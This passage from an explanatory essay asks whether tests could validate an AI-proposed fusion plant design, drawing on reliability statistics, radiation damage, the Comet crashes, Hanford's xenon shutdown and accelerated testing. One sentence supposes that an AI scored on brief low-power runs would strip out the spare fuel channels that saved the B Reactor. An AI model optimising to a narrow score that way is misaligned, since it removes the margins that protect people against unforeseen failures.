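
They then asked what a team would have to believe in advance to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the machine had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the team would have to give it a 45.8% chance before the test. The test would add about four percentage points, and even less in their other example, so nearly all the team's confidence would come from what it believed beforehand.

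In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, someone who had worked on a Bayesian version of the RAND calculation makes a similar comment. The writer objects that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives, but adds that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on how confident one was beforehand.

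Prior knowledge can save a lot of testing when the target is modest. For the pump that has to average ten years between failures, a team starting from the know-nothing prior again needs 30 failure-free device-years. If identical pumps have already run for 20 device-years elsewhere without failing, the team needs only 10 more. If the new pump differs enough that the team counts those years at half value, it needs 20 more.

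Another kind of saving comes from knowing how much a material varies. Suppose a team breaks a few specimens of a new steel and finds an average strength of 500 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 25. It wants a strength that the next specimen will exceed with 95% probability. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the usual statistical method subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows as the sample shrinks:

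| Specimens tested | Standard deviations subtracted | Strength the team can count on (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 416 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 452 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 459 |

Most of the penalty for having only three specimens comes from not knowing whether 25 is the right standard deviation. If long experience with similar steels had established that figure, the team would subtract only 1.90 standard deviations after three specimens and could count on about 453 megapascals. Knowing the standard deviation would help slightly more than running seven extra tests.

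Different ways of representing ignorance also give different results. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to low failure rates, cuts the pump's requirement from 30 device-years to 19. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, cite such differences as a reason to use real knowledge wherever it exists. They also warn that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. Their advice is good for people who have such knowledge, but anyone who invents a confident prior for an opaque design is assuming the conclusion.

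### Prior knowledge of an unfamiliar design

A team has some prior knowledge even when an AI's design looks unlike any earlier one. If the blanket uses a familiar steel, the team knows that steel's strength and how much the strength varies, within the conditions where people have tested it.

The service record of earlier designs is harder to apply to a new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such a record can mislead because the sample of earlier products is too small or because the new product doesn't belong with them. More data helps only with the first problem. For the second, engineers need a measure of how similar two designs are, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing one exists for software. A team seems unlikely to have a better measure for a machine it doesn't understand.

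Engineers also gain confidence by changing a trusted design a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini caution that even small changes can go wrong, since reinforcing one part of a structure may shift the strain to another part that cannot bear it. An engineer who knows how the structure carries its load can check for this. A design that an AI produced from scratch has no trusted predecessor, although people could ask the AI to stay close to an existing machine and accept a worse design.

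The designer's own record is another possible source of evidence. If a method has produced n successful designs out of n, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, the estimated chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, or about 92%. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row. Each success has to be a design that met its full requirement in service, and nobody will have 98 fusion plants for a very long time. The AI could build a record on pumps or antennas sooner, but that raises the similarity problem again. The count would also be biased if people included only the designs they had picked as the best.

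A simple calculation shows the effect of losing a prior. Suppose a design either has a hidden flaw or never fails, and a prototype runs for three years without trouble. The percentages in the first column are invented. A team with good reasons to think it has ruled out most flaws might start at 5%, and a team that cannot tell might start at 50%.

| Chance of a flaw before the test | After three good years, if the flaw causes a failure about once a year | After three good years, if it causes one about every ten years |
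|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 50% | 5% | 43% |

Testing works well for both teams against the more frequent flaw. The team that started at 50% ends up at 5%, where the other team began. Against the rarer flaw, three years of successful tests barely help either team, and the initial gap between them hardly changes. Understanding a design therefore helps most with the failures that tests are least likely to find.

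This assumes that the first team's 5% is justified. People who understand a design can still be wrong about it, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that a strong prior needs a scientific basis. Many engineers have made confident claims for design methods on little evidence. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" about software later turned out to be false. Without such figures for physical designs, a team can't say how much its understanding should lower the chance of a hidden flaw.

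## Which failures appear only late in operation?

Many parts of a power plant become more likely to fail as they age, because metal accumulates neutron damage, cracks lengthen with each load, and unwanted substances build up. A part can therefore pass every early test and still fail in its fifth year. The formulas for estimating reliability from a run of successful tests omit this increase in risk with age.

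Late failures depend on how much of something has accumulated, such as radiation dose, load cycles, hours in hot water, a by-product, or the number of people exposed. This can take years or only hours. One reactor described below was stopped within hours by a substance that no earlier reactor had run hard enough to produce in quantity.

### Swelling

In a fusion plant, the late failures that physicists can best predict are in the first wall and the blanket. When a neutron knocks an atom out of place, it leaves an empty site (a vacancy) and an extra atom squeezed between others (an interstitial). Most of these soon meet and cancel out. But crystals also contain dislocations, lines along which the rows of atoms are out of step, and these absorb interstitials slightly more readily than vacancies. The surplus vacancies drift through the metal and form clusters. Small clusters tend to dissolve,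 but those above a critical size grow into voids, and the metal expands. *Void Nucleation, Growth, and Coalescence in Irradiated Metals* (2008) models this process, including the merging of voids.

Because voids have to form before they can grow, a metal may hardly swell at all until it reaches an incubation dose, D₀. After that it swells at a roughly constant rate, R, so that at a dose D the swelling is

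S = R × (D − D₀)

Suppose a steel has an incubation dose of 50 dpa and then swells by 0.2% per dpa (these numbers are invented). A sample irradiated to 40 dpa shows no swelling. At 100 dpa, the steel has swollen by 10% in volume, or about 3% in each direction, which would make a three-metre panel almost ten centimetres longer. A team extrapolating from tests up to 40 dpa would have predicted no swelling at 100 dpa.

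Swelling also depends on temperature. Vacancies barely move in cold metal, and in very hot metal they leave the voids as fast as they arrive, so swelling peaks at a temperature in between. For tungsten, a candidate for the surface of the first wall, *Damage dose dependence of deuterium retention in high-temperature self-ion irradiated tungsten* (2026) cites maximum swelling of 0.9% at 1,100 °C, after only 1 dpa of neutron damage. A first wall is hot on one face and cooled on the other, so one layer could be near the worst temperature even if a sample tested at another temperature swells little.

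The leading steels for a demonstration fusion plant resist swelling because of their crystal structure. But fusion neutrons also produce hydrogen and helium inside the metal. *Evolution of cavities in BCC-Fe with coexisting H and He* (2025) cites experiments in which these steels swelled more when researchers implanted both gases during irradiation than when they implanted one or neither. Physicists still do not know exactly what the hydrogen does. They also have no intense source of fusion neutrons, so they use ion beams instead.

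### Helium

Helium can also make metal brittle. It hardly dissolves in metal, so its atoms migrate until something traps them, often a grain boundary, where two crystals meet. Bubbles form there and weaken the boundary until the metal cracks along it instead of stretching.

*Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials* (2013) calculates that, in one conceptual demonstration plant, iron in the layer nearest the plasma would gain up to 140 helium atoms per million iron atoms for each year at full power. Irradiated steel fractures differently once it contains about 400 per million. The surface layer would reach that level in just under three years at full power, or more than eight calendar years if the plant ran a third of the time. Within the blanket, the rate falls below 10 per million a year, so the same steel would take over 40 years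 to reach that level. A test result for one position may therefore not apply to another nearby.

A part can also become hard to repair long before it becomes weak. *ARC* (2014), an early study of the fusion plant of that name, reports that a type of steel considered for fusion survives 500 helium atoms per million atoms with some loss of ductility. Yet initial tests suggested that welding irradiated steel might become a problem at around 1 per million. The plant's blanket tank would reach that level in about two years, and the study concludes that operators would then need to replace it. An engineer who tested only the tank's strength at that point would find little wrong with it, and the problem would show up when a repair crew tried to weld it.

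The study considered Inconel 718 for the vacuum vessel, although researchers had hardly examined how this nickel alloy behaves under fusion neutrons. It gave the vessel an expected life of at least 6 to 12 months and listed learning about such neutron effects as one reason to build the machine.

### Fatigue and creep

A tokamak that runs in pulses heats and cools its walls each time. With two-hour pulses, that would come to about 4,000 cycles in a year of near-continuous operation. Each cycle strains the metal, and where the strain is greatest a small crack forms and grows. This is fatigue. Engineers often describe the growth of a crack of length a over N cycles with the formula

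da/dN = C × (Δσ × √(πa))^m

where Δσ is the range of stress in each cycle, and C and m depend on the material. For many metals m is between 2 and 4. If it is 4, a crack that grows from 0.1 millimetres to 10 millimetres spends about 91% of the cycles reaching the first millimetre. So for most of its life the part looks sound, and then it fails quickly.

Creep is the slow stretching of a metal under a steady load that is too small to deform it immediately. Heat and irradiation speed it up. A first wall would creep during each pulse and fatigue from one pulse to the next.

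The de Havilland Comet, which in 1952 became the first jet airliner to carry passengers, is a famous case of fatigue. Its cabin pressure was about 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, a difference roughly 50% greater than in other airliners. British rules required a test at one and a third times this working pressure. De Havilland tested a full-size front section of the cabin at up to twice the working pressure, and applied slightly more than the working pressure another 2,000 times.

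The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains why pressure testing the cabin seemed sufficient. De Havilland, the Air Registration Board and other experts believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. De Havilland also knew that a laboratory can seldom fully reproduce service conditions, and that it had to supplement its tests with calculation and experience.

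In 1953, as officials were drafting fatigue rules for cabins, de Havilland pressurised the same front section about 16,000 more times before it cracked at the corner of a window. The company planned to fly each aircraft for only 10,000 cycles, so it took the result as proof of an ample margin.

A Comet broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954, after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying Comets while engineers modified them to cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested", a phrase quoted in the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, but those possibilities did not include cabin fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing all 21 people on board.

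Investigators then put another Comet in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly. Its cabin failed at a window corner after 3,060 cycles, counting its earlier flights. The FAA explains that the double-pressure test had deformed the metal at the window corners of de Havilland's test section. This cold-working made the corners more resistant to fatigue than those of any Comet in service, so de Havilland's later fatigue test measured the life of a stronger cabin than the one passengers flew in.

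A longer test would not have solved De Havilland's problem. Its test had already produced the right kind of failure, at a window corner, but after the wrong number of cycles. The front section had already been used for strength tests, and a new one would probably have failed much earlier. In 1956 British rules began to require a cabin that had not been used for strength tests. Better theory could also have helped. De Havilland had calculated that the average stress around the window corners was less than half the metal's strength. Its engineers doubted that a more detailed calculation would be any more accurate, so they relied on tests. Later measurements found much higher stresses at the corners themselves.

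### Slow corrosion

Liquid metal in a blanket can dissolve steel from the hot part of a loop and deposit it in the cool part. The first sign may be a leak or a blockage, perhaps after years. Water can also crack metal under tension, a process called stress corrosion cracking. This requires a vulnerable metal, enough stress and the right chemistry, and the metal may show no visible sign for a long time before a crack starts.

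Builders of pressurised water reactors used a nickel alloy, Alloy 600 or Inconel 600, for steam generator tubes. Hot water from the reactor flows through these tubes and boils a separate supply of water. Around 1960 Henri Coriou, at the French atomic energy commission, reported that the alloy cracked in pure water at 350 °C. *The saga of Alloy 600 at the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique* (Pinard Legry, 2016) describes how American researchers ran tests at the same time that gave contradictory results. The alloy went into reactors, and tubes later cracked in service.

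*Review of the stress corrosion cracking of Inconel 600* reports that by the mid-1970s several research groups had produced such cracks in the laboratory, while only a fraction of a percent of the tubes in reactors had cracked. A failure this uncommon is easy to miss even in a realistic test. If half a percent of tubes crack, a test of 100 tubes has a 61% chance of finding no cracks, but a steam generator has thousands of tubes, so some of them would almost certainly crack.

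Heating an alloy so that carbides form at its grain boundaries usually makes it more likely to crack. The same review reports that the French data showed the opposite in hot water without oxygen. Alloy 600 with these carbides did not crack, while alloy heated to a higher temperature did. An engineer who applied the usual rule could have chosen the wrong treatment.

A test had caught the problem before it appeared in service, but engineers lacked an explanation they could use to decide which laboratory's results applied to a reactor. A team with an AI-proposed design could also have to choose between conflicting test results, with even less theory to help.

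Since the late 1980s, builders have used Alloy 690 instead of Alloy 600. According to a paper published by AMPP, an association of corrosion engineers, nobody had yet reported this type of cracking in Alloy 690 components, but a growing number of cases had appeared in stainless steel parts of pressurised water reactors after long exposure. Engineers had chosen these steels largely because they resist corrosion in hot water. A longer laboratory test might have revealed the problem, but only if the parts were under the same stresses as in a reactor.

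### By-products

In September 1944, engineers at Hanford, Washington, started the B Reactor, the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. Its predecessor, the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, was designed for 1,000 kilowatts and each Hanford reactor for 250,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*. The B Reactor's core was only a few times larger than X-10's, so its neutron flux would be far more intense.

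Early on 27 September the reactor reached a higher power than any before it, though only a fraction of its design capacity. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the power began to fall after three hours and that the reactor had shut down by the evening of the next day. It started up again the following morning.

The cause was xenon-135. Fission produces iodine-135, half of which turns into xenon-135 in about 6.6 hours. Half of the xenon decays in about nine hours, unless it absorbs a neutron first, and it absorbs neutrons extraordinarily well. If φ is the neutron flux, σ is xenon's tendency to absorb neutrons and λ is its decay rate, then once the xenon level is steady, the drain on the reactor's neutrons is the following fraction of its maximum:

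σφ / (λ + σφ)

When xenon is absorbing neutrons as fast as it decays (σφ = λ), its drain on the reactor's neutrons is half the maximum. At a hundredth of that flux, the drain is about 1% of the maximum. Low-power experiments could therefore measure everything else correctly and still miss the xenon. The B Reactor recovered because xenon decays. After the shutdown, iodine already in the fuel kept turning into xenon for some hours, but without fission hardly any new iodine formed, so the xenon eventually fell low enough for the reactor to restart.

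*Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) describes how close the project came to failure. The calculations gave a minimum of about 1,500 channels full of fuel, which was nearly right for a reactor without xenon. Loading more fuel at first only slowed the shutdown. The reactor finally held its power with about 1,950 of its roughly 2,000 channels loaded, which used about nine tenths of the spare channels. If the spares had run out, Bankoff writes, the reactor would have been inoperable.

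Two accounts explain why the spares existed. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, who led the design work at the chemical company DuPont and followed his profession's custom of adding a third to the required capacity. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952) says that people had expected some fission products to absorb neutrons strongly, and had provided extra capacity without knowing which ones would. The Nuclear Museum names the physicist John Wheeler among those who worried about this. But the strongest absorber then known measured about 50,000 barns, the unit used for neutron absorption, while xenon-135 measured about 3.5 million.

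Both accounts could be true. In either case, the engineers did not need to predict xenon to overcome it, but they did need the right kind of margin, since thicker shielding or larger pumps would not have helped. A longer test would have revealed the problem within a day or so, but only at a high neutron flux, and the B Reactor was the first machine to combine long runs with high flux at this scale.

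The first wall of a fusion reactor could also slowly accumulate fuel, because radiation damage creates sites that trap hydrogen atoms. In *Damage dose dependence of deuterium retention in high-temperature self-ion irradiated tungsten*, researchers damaged tungsten with ions at about 1,080 °C and exposed it to deuterium. Tungsten damaged to 2.3 displacements per atom (dpa) trapped about five times as much deuterium as tungsten damaged to 0.1 dpa, and nearly as much as tungsten damaged at room temperature can hold. A team with only the 0.1 dpa result might have concluded that a hot wall would trap little fuel. In a power plant, some of the trapped fuel would be tritium, which is radioactive and scarce.

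### Harm at scale

Some products work as intended but cause harm that becomes visible only after many people have used them. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses leaded gasoline as an example of a problem that iterative design, the cycle of building something, seeing what goes wrong and changing the design, can miss. A quick laboratory test could confirm that lead made engines run more smoothly. Wentworth argues that a laboratory test could not have revealed the harm to people, because it would have had to run for decades and on a large scale, as public use of the fuel eventually did.

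He argues that people could fail to notice something truly dangerous. Deaths attract attention, but lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and such changes are harder to see. A calculation supports his argument. Suppose an exposure lowers each child's IQ by two points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 900 exposed children and 900 otherwise similar unexposed children, and would have to wait for them to grow up. Few people would fund such a study unless they already suspected harm.

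The harm from leaded gasoline could have been foreseen, though not from an engine test. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Anyone who asked where the lead in the exhaust went could have measured it in the blood of people living near busy roads, long before its effects on a whole population were clear. Similarly, engineers can already ask where tritium from small, routine leaks at a fleet of fusion plants would go, because they know that tritium passes through hot metal.

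### Foreseen and unforeseen failures

The table lists the cases by how long it took for the first sign to appear in service.

| Case | First sign | What people had tested | Damage | Would a longer test have caught it? | Had anyone foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford B Reactor | Three hours at record power | Smaller reactors and low-power measurements | A shutdown, overcome with spare fuel channels | Yes, at high neutron flux | In general terms, but not xenon or its strength |
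| Comet | 20 months | A cabin section strengthened by an earlier test | Two aircraft and 56 lives | No, but a new cabin section probably would | In wings, but not in cabins that had passed at double pressure |
| Alloy 600 | Years | Samples in hot water, with conflicting results | Cracked tubes and a change of alloy | A laboratory test had already caught it | Yes, from that test |
| Stainless steel in reactors | Long exposure | Resistance to corrosion | Cracks in a growing number of parts | Possibly, under realistic stress | Engineers knew of such cracking but expected these steels to resist it |
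| Leaded gasoline | Decades | Engines | Harm to people's minds | Only with large numbers of people over decades | Lead's toxicity, but not the extent of the harm |

None of these failures came entirely without warning, but theory never predicted both the failure and its size. Fusion engineers are in a better position with helium and swelling, because physicists have described both mechanisms before anyone has built a fusion power plant. Engineers can estimate when helium will reach a dangerous level. If they calculate 140 helium atoms per million after a year, they can take a sample after a year and measure the helium, without waiting for the wall to crack. Engineers who understand a mechanism can thus measure its progress before it causes a failure, and inspectors have a reason to look in a particular place.

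Much of this knowledge applies even to a design that nobody understands. Helium builds up in a given steel at a rate that depends on the neutrons reaching it, whether a person or an AI designed the wall. A standard computer analysis can also find high stress at the corner of a window even if nobody knows why the window has that shape. A team that knows the materials can therefore foresee many late failures in an AI-proposed plant. It will have more trouble with an unfamiliar material, or with familiar materials put together in a new way.

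The Comet is a warning against relying too heavily on human understanding. Its designers had an explanation of why their double-pressure test ruled out fatigue, and other experts agreed, but the explanation was wrong. The designers' confidence in it made it easier to accept the misleading result of 16,000 cycles.

Margins can protect against failures that nobody has predicted, as the spare fuel channels did in Hanford's B Reactor, but they look like waste until someone needs them. When Berger and colleagues had AI agents design mechanical parts, a part missed its target if it was more than five times as strong as necessary. An AI told to minimise the number of fuel channels, and scored on brief runs at low power, would have proposed a B Reactor with about 1,500 channels and no spares.

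## Can years of service be compressed into a short test?

An accelerated test exposes a part to harsher conditions than it will meet in service, such as more heat, voltage or radiation, so that it ages faster. A few weeks in a laboratory can then stand for years in a plant, and a team can look for late failures before it builds anything large. This works only if the harsher conditions speed up the same process that would end the part's life in service. NASA includes this condition in its description of accelerated tests for semiconductors, and *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) puts it first among its guidelines.

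The simplest way to accelerate a test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, it would reach the same number of loads in about ten months. The tester has to assume only that wear depends on the number of loads, not the time between them, but even this can be wrong. A toaster that never cools between cycles gets hotter than it would in a kitchen, and some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

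A fusion team might test a first wall on a rig that runs ten-minute pulses instead of two-hour ones. The rig could then fit a year's worth of pulses, about 4,000, into four weeks. But the metal also creeps while it is hot, and each short pulse would allow only a twelfth as much time for creep. The rig would therefore test fatigue well but test the combination of fatigue and creep poorly.

### Heat and hidden mechanisms

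Testers often use heat, because most chemical reactions run faster when hot. The Arrhenius formula gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours in service that each hour of testing stands for:

exp[(Ea/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin), and Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier that atoms must cross for the reaction to happen. Suppose a manufacturer tests a chip at 125 °C that will run at 55 °C. If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts (eV), the factor is about 78, and 1,000 hours of testing represent nearly nine years of use. If it is 0.3 eV, the factor is about 6.5, and the same test represents about nine months.

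Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses the 0.7 eV activation energy with these two temperatures. The company multiplies its test hours by the acceleration factor before calculating a failure rate, so an error in the activation energy makes the failure rate wrong too. If 100 chips survive 1,000 hours, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 0.34% failures a year with 0.7 eV, and 4.1% with 0.3 eV.

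A team can measure the activation energy without any theory of the design by testing parts at several temperatures and seeing how much sooner they fail as the temperature rises. In one experiment that Escobar and Meeker describe, none of 30 electronic devices failed at 10 °C, 10 of 100 at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. Engineers fitted a line through such results and read off the life at the operating temperature.

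This goes wrong when two processes compete. In the invented example below, process A has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and process B has one of 0.3 eV. Each would destroy the part after the number of hours shown.

| Temperature | Process A | Process B | Which destroys the part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 °C (test) | 1,000 | 5,000 | A |
| 105 °C (test) | 2,900 | 7,900 | A |
| 85 °C (test) | 9,800 | 13,300 | A |
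| 55 °C (service) | 77,700 | 32,300 | B |

The three tests agree with one another, and every failed part shows the same damage. The team would still predict a life of nearly nine years for a part that would fail in under four. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data usually have little power to detect errors in the model, and almost none to detect errors close to service conditions.

Harsh test conditions can also cause a failure that would never occur in service. In a study of light-emitting diodes, a new failure mode appeared at the highest temperature and current. When engineers included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, so they knew something was wrong. A wrong but believable estimate would have been harder to catch.

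Experience can make up for some missing theory. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of springs in which the estimated number of cycles by which 10% would fail was either 900 million or 84 million, depending on the curve analysts used to extrapolate. The data favoured the longer estimate but could not rule out the shorter one. The engineers had seen the same failure mode in similar materials, so they had reason to prefer a curve close to the one that gave the longer estimate. A team with an unfamiliar design would have had to plan for the whole range.

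The reliability engineer Ralph Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but thought that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". Chipmakers routinely use factors above 10, but they have sold enormous numbers of similar chips and can compare their predictions with failures in use. Builders of nuclear plants have less evidence of this kind for the slow-aging polymers in their cables and seals. Energiforsk's *Use limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations* (2026) found no broad agreement among specialists on how to predict the life of these materials from high-temperature tests.

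Some accelerated tests aim only to find a product's weak points, not to predict how long it will last. Engineers shake, heat and chill the product until it breaks. This suits an opaque design, since nobody has to guess the weak points in advance. But the engineers still have to judge whether each failure could happen in service. Escobar and Meeker mention a company that spent heavily on removing a failure that would never have happened in service.

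### Ion beams

Fusion engineers would like to accelerate neutron damage. Ion beams can do this because heavy ions displace atoms about a thousand times faster than the neutrons in a reactor do, according to Murray's July 2026 article about work at the University of Michigan, *Ion Beams Speed Qualification for Nuclear Materials*. The ions also leave the metal much less radioactive, so it is easier to examine.

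*Predicting structural material degradation in advanced nuclear reactors with ion irradiation* (Taller, VanCoevering and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed success. The team used beams of iron and helium to reproduce, in about a day, the pattern of cavities found in samples of T91 steel that had spent about two years in BOR-60, a Russian research reactor.

To get this match, they also had to raise the temperature and inject more helium. At a thousand times the damage rate, vacancies and displaced atoms form so close together in time that more of them cancel out, and the metal has to be hotter for the rest to move and gather as they would in a reactor. The researchers' model gave an increase of about 70 °C, which agreed with the experiments. The standard theory gives 120 °C, but it leaves out helium, which settles at certain sites in the metal and helps cavities form there, especially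 when damage is slow. They had to inject about 18 times as much helium per dpa as the reactor produced, because in a one-day test much of the helium gets stuck elsewhere in the metal and has no time to reach the cavities.

An ion test at the wrong temperature could have missed the problem completely. For the sample irradiated in the reactor at 415 °C, the standard theory implies an ion test at about 535 °C. The reactor sample contained voids, but steel that Taller and colleagues irradiated with ions at 520 °C had almost none. A team that followed the standard theory would probably have concluded that the steel did not form voids at 415 °C.

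Even with the better corrections, the match was uneven:

| In the reactor | Swelling | With ions | Swelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 376 °C, 17.1 dpa | 0.016% | 445 °C, 16.6 dpa | 0.012% |
| 415 °C, 18.6 dpa | 0.006% | 460 °C, 16.6 dpa | 0.017% |
| 378 °C, 35 dpa | 0.033% | 445 °C, 35 dpa | 0.036% |

The first and third pairs agree within the measurement error of about 27%, but the second does not. In the first pair, the reactor sample also had nearly seven times as many small bubbles. All of these samples had barely begun to swell. The researchers' model predicts that by 150 dpa the test would need less extra helium, so test settings that work early in a steel's life may not work later.

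Other metals need other corrections. *Superior radiation-resistant nanoengineered austenitic 304L stainless steel* uses a calculated correction of 110 °C to compare ion damage at 500 °C with neutron damage at 390 °C, and finds that the neutrons still caused more swelling. This may be partly because the ion beam added no helium. *Atomistic simulations of irradiation damage on the engineering timescale* (Boleininger, Mason and colleagues, 2025) simulates three damage rates in tungsten and finds that slower damage leaves fewer defects. An ion test at the temperature of a real wall could therefore exaggerate the damage in tungsten, including the number of sites that trap tritium.

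Ions also penetrate only a thin layer. Taller and colleagues examined the top 500 to 700 nanometres, about a hundredth of the width of a hair. That layer is too thin to weld or to stretch until it breaks, so researchers press a tiny diamond tip into the surface and estimate the metal's strength from its hardness. Taller and Kumari (2025), in *Report on the Integration of Experimental and Modeling Data*, did this for a 3D-printed stainless steel. At 2 dpa, their estimates overlapped with measured strengths of the same steel after neutron irradiation. But the two sets of samples contained different defects, and the researchers called any temperature correction from so few data "speculative at best". They have also published strength estimates for 10 dpa, before anyone has tested neutron-irradiated samples at that dose. Those tests will be a better check, because the researchers could not have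 adjusted their estimates to fit the results.

Specialists disagree about how close ions have come to replacing neutrons. Gary Was, who led much of the Michigan work, told Murray that models and measurements of strength agreed very well. MIT Plasma Science and Fusion Center's *The Neutron-Ion Handshake*, which concerns materials for the ARC power plant, says a match between the two kinds of irradiation is still elusive, partly because old neutron data are scarce. Both could be right if the first view is about fission steels, which can be compared with samples from reactors, and the second is about fusion materials, which mostly lack such samples. A new alloy in an AI-proposed design would have no reactor samples for comparison.

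### Fission reactors

Fission reactors can irradiate thick samples with neutrons, but they save little time. The BOR-60 reactor damages steel at about 25 displacements per atom (dpa) a year, roughly the rate expected at the first wall of a fusion plant. The larger problem is that fission neutrons have less energy than fusion neutrons and produce much less helium in the steel. In BOR-60, the T91 steel gained about 0.22 helium atoms per million atoms for each dpa, while steel near a fusion plasma would gain roughly 10 to 15.

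Steel in the BOR-60 fission reactor would take about 70 years to reach the 400 helium atoms per million at which its fracture changes, by which point it would have received about 1,800 displacements per atom (dpa). Steel in a fusion plant could reach that concentration at 40 dpa or less. A sample could therefore receive a full fusion dose, measured in dpa, in a fission reactor and pass every strength test without revealing anything about helium embrittlement. *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials* questions whether dpa should be the universal measure of damage, partly because it can hide such differences.

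Another kind of neutron source produces too much helium for the damage it causes, rather than too little. In *Synergetic Effect of Irradiation and Helium on Microstructure and Mechanical Property*, Yan, Gong and Tong studied Eurofer97, a leading candidate steel for fusion, after irradiation in a Swiss machine that fires protons at a heavy metal target. They report doses of up to 20 dpa and up to 1,740 helium atoms per million. If both maximums came from the same samples, that is 87 per dpa, which is several times too high. Comparing the two kinds of source can at least show researchers how much difference helium makes. To get the ratio right, they need a dedicated source such as the planned IFMIF-DONES, which *Computational materials assessment* (2025) judges adequate for four fusion materials, based on modelling.

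### Qualifying nuclear fuel in five years

The nuclear industry has tried to shorten its testing by using more theory. Qualifying a new reactor fuel, which means showing that it behaves as the safety case assumes, has historically taken more than 20 years. Developers irradiated complete fuel rods in one long test after another. The *Accelerated Fuel Qualification White Paper* (2021), by a working group of companies and US national laboratories, proposed cutting qualification to as few as five years.

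Developers would first list the phenomena that affect the fuel and rank each by its importance and how well people understand it. They would then build physics-based models of the important ones and check these with small experiments, run in parallel and sometimes at accelerated rates. In one example, researchers calculated from the behaviour of individual atoms how gas escapes from a uranium fuel with added chromium oxide, and the result agreed well with measurements from a test reactor. With such a model, developers could change the fuel's chemistry without starting a new series of irradiations. They would need fewer tests of complete rods, but the working group's plan kept the final one, a demonstration at nearly full scale under realistic conditions.

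In January 2026, Faibish and Stanek's *Special Issue on Accelerated Fuel Qualification* still described five years as a goal. It introduced seven papers that use parts of the method, including Choi, Rizk and colleagues' (2026) *Accelerated Fuel Qualification of Fast Modular Reactor Fuel in a Thermal Reactor*, which simulates accelerated tests of a new fuel. No fuel appears to have gone through the whole process in five years, but a fuel that started when the white paper came out would only now, in October 2026, be reaching its fifth year, so this is not yet evidence of failure. The claim has also narrowed in places. *Integrating advanced modeling and accelerated testing* promises five to seven years for just the first stages of qualification.

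Whatever the final figure is, developers would save these years by understanding the fuel better. A team that wanted to accept an AI's design on test results alone could not use this method to speed up its tests.

### Which knowledge is enough

A team can run a useful accelerated test without knowing why the AI chose a design. To test a piece of steel, the team needs to know which process will limit the steel's life, how the speed of that process changes between test and service conditions, and whether another process could overtake it. Materials scientists already know much of this for familiar steels. The knowledge needed can also be quite narrow. For example, Idaho National Laboratory advises researchers to identify the kind of radiation damage that controls the property they care about and reproduce that, because ion irradiation cannot reproduce every kind at once.

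When a part's shape affects how it ages, a team needs to understand more than the material. Suppose the team wants to speed up corrosion in the AI-designed cooling channels by running the liquid metal hotter. The extra heat can also change how the metal flows, so the corrosion might move to a different bend. To know whether the hot test still represents the plant, the team would have to understand how the channels affect the flow, which is the part of the design nobody can explain.

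The team can rely less on theory by accelerating the tests less and by keeping some samples at service conditions as a check. In the example with two competing processes, a part kept at 55 °C for a year would have used up 11% of its life through process A and 27% through process B, if both advance steadily. An engineer who measured both would discover the mistake almost three years before the first failure. An engineer who measured only process A, because it was the only one seen in the hot tests, would find the 11% that the tests had predicted and miss the mistake.

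## What do fusion test facilities cost, and how long do they take?

Accelerated tests can replace only some of a part's years in service, so fusion developers also need machines that reproduce a plant's real conditions. Most of these machines are late, under construction or only planned. They also have different uses, and a machine that tests a plasma may not show how long a steel will last, while a neutron source for testing steel has no plasma.

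### Plasma

ITER is the largest test of whether a plasma performs well enough for a power plant. Its builders want 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds at a time. Construction began in 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Libertatea's *Cel mai mare reactor termonuclear din Europa se folosește de expertiză rusească* gives 2016 as the original completion date and cites a US Congressional Research Service cost estimate of $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars. Any total is uncertain because the members contribute mostly parts and buildings, not money.

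In 2024 ITER adopted a new schedule that delays the start of operation with deuterium and tritium by four years, from 2035 to 2039. Research is now due to start in 2034, nine years after the first plasma in the old plan, but the two milestones aren't comparable. ITER (2024) explains that the 2025 plasma would have been a brief, low-energy test of little scientific value, with years of assembly still to come. The new plan also added €5 billion to the cost, a figure that the members were still reviewing when ITER announced it.

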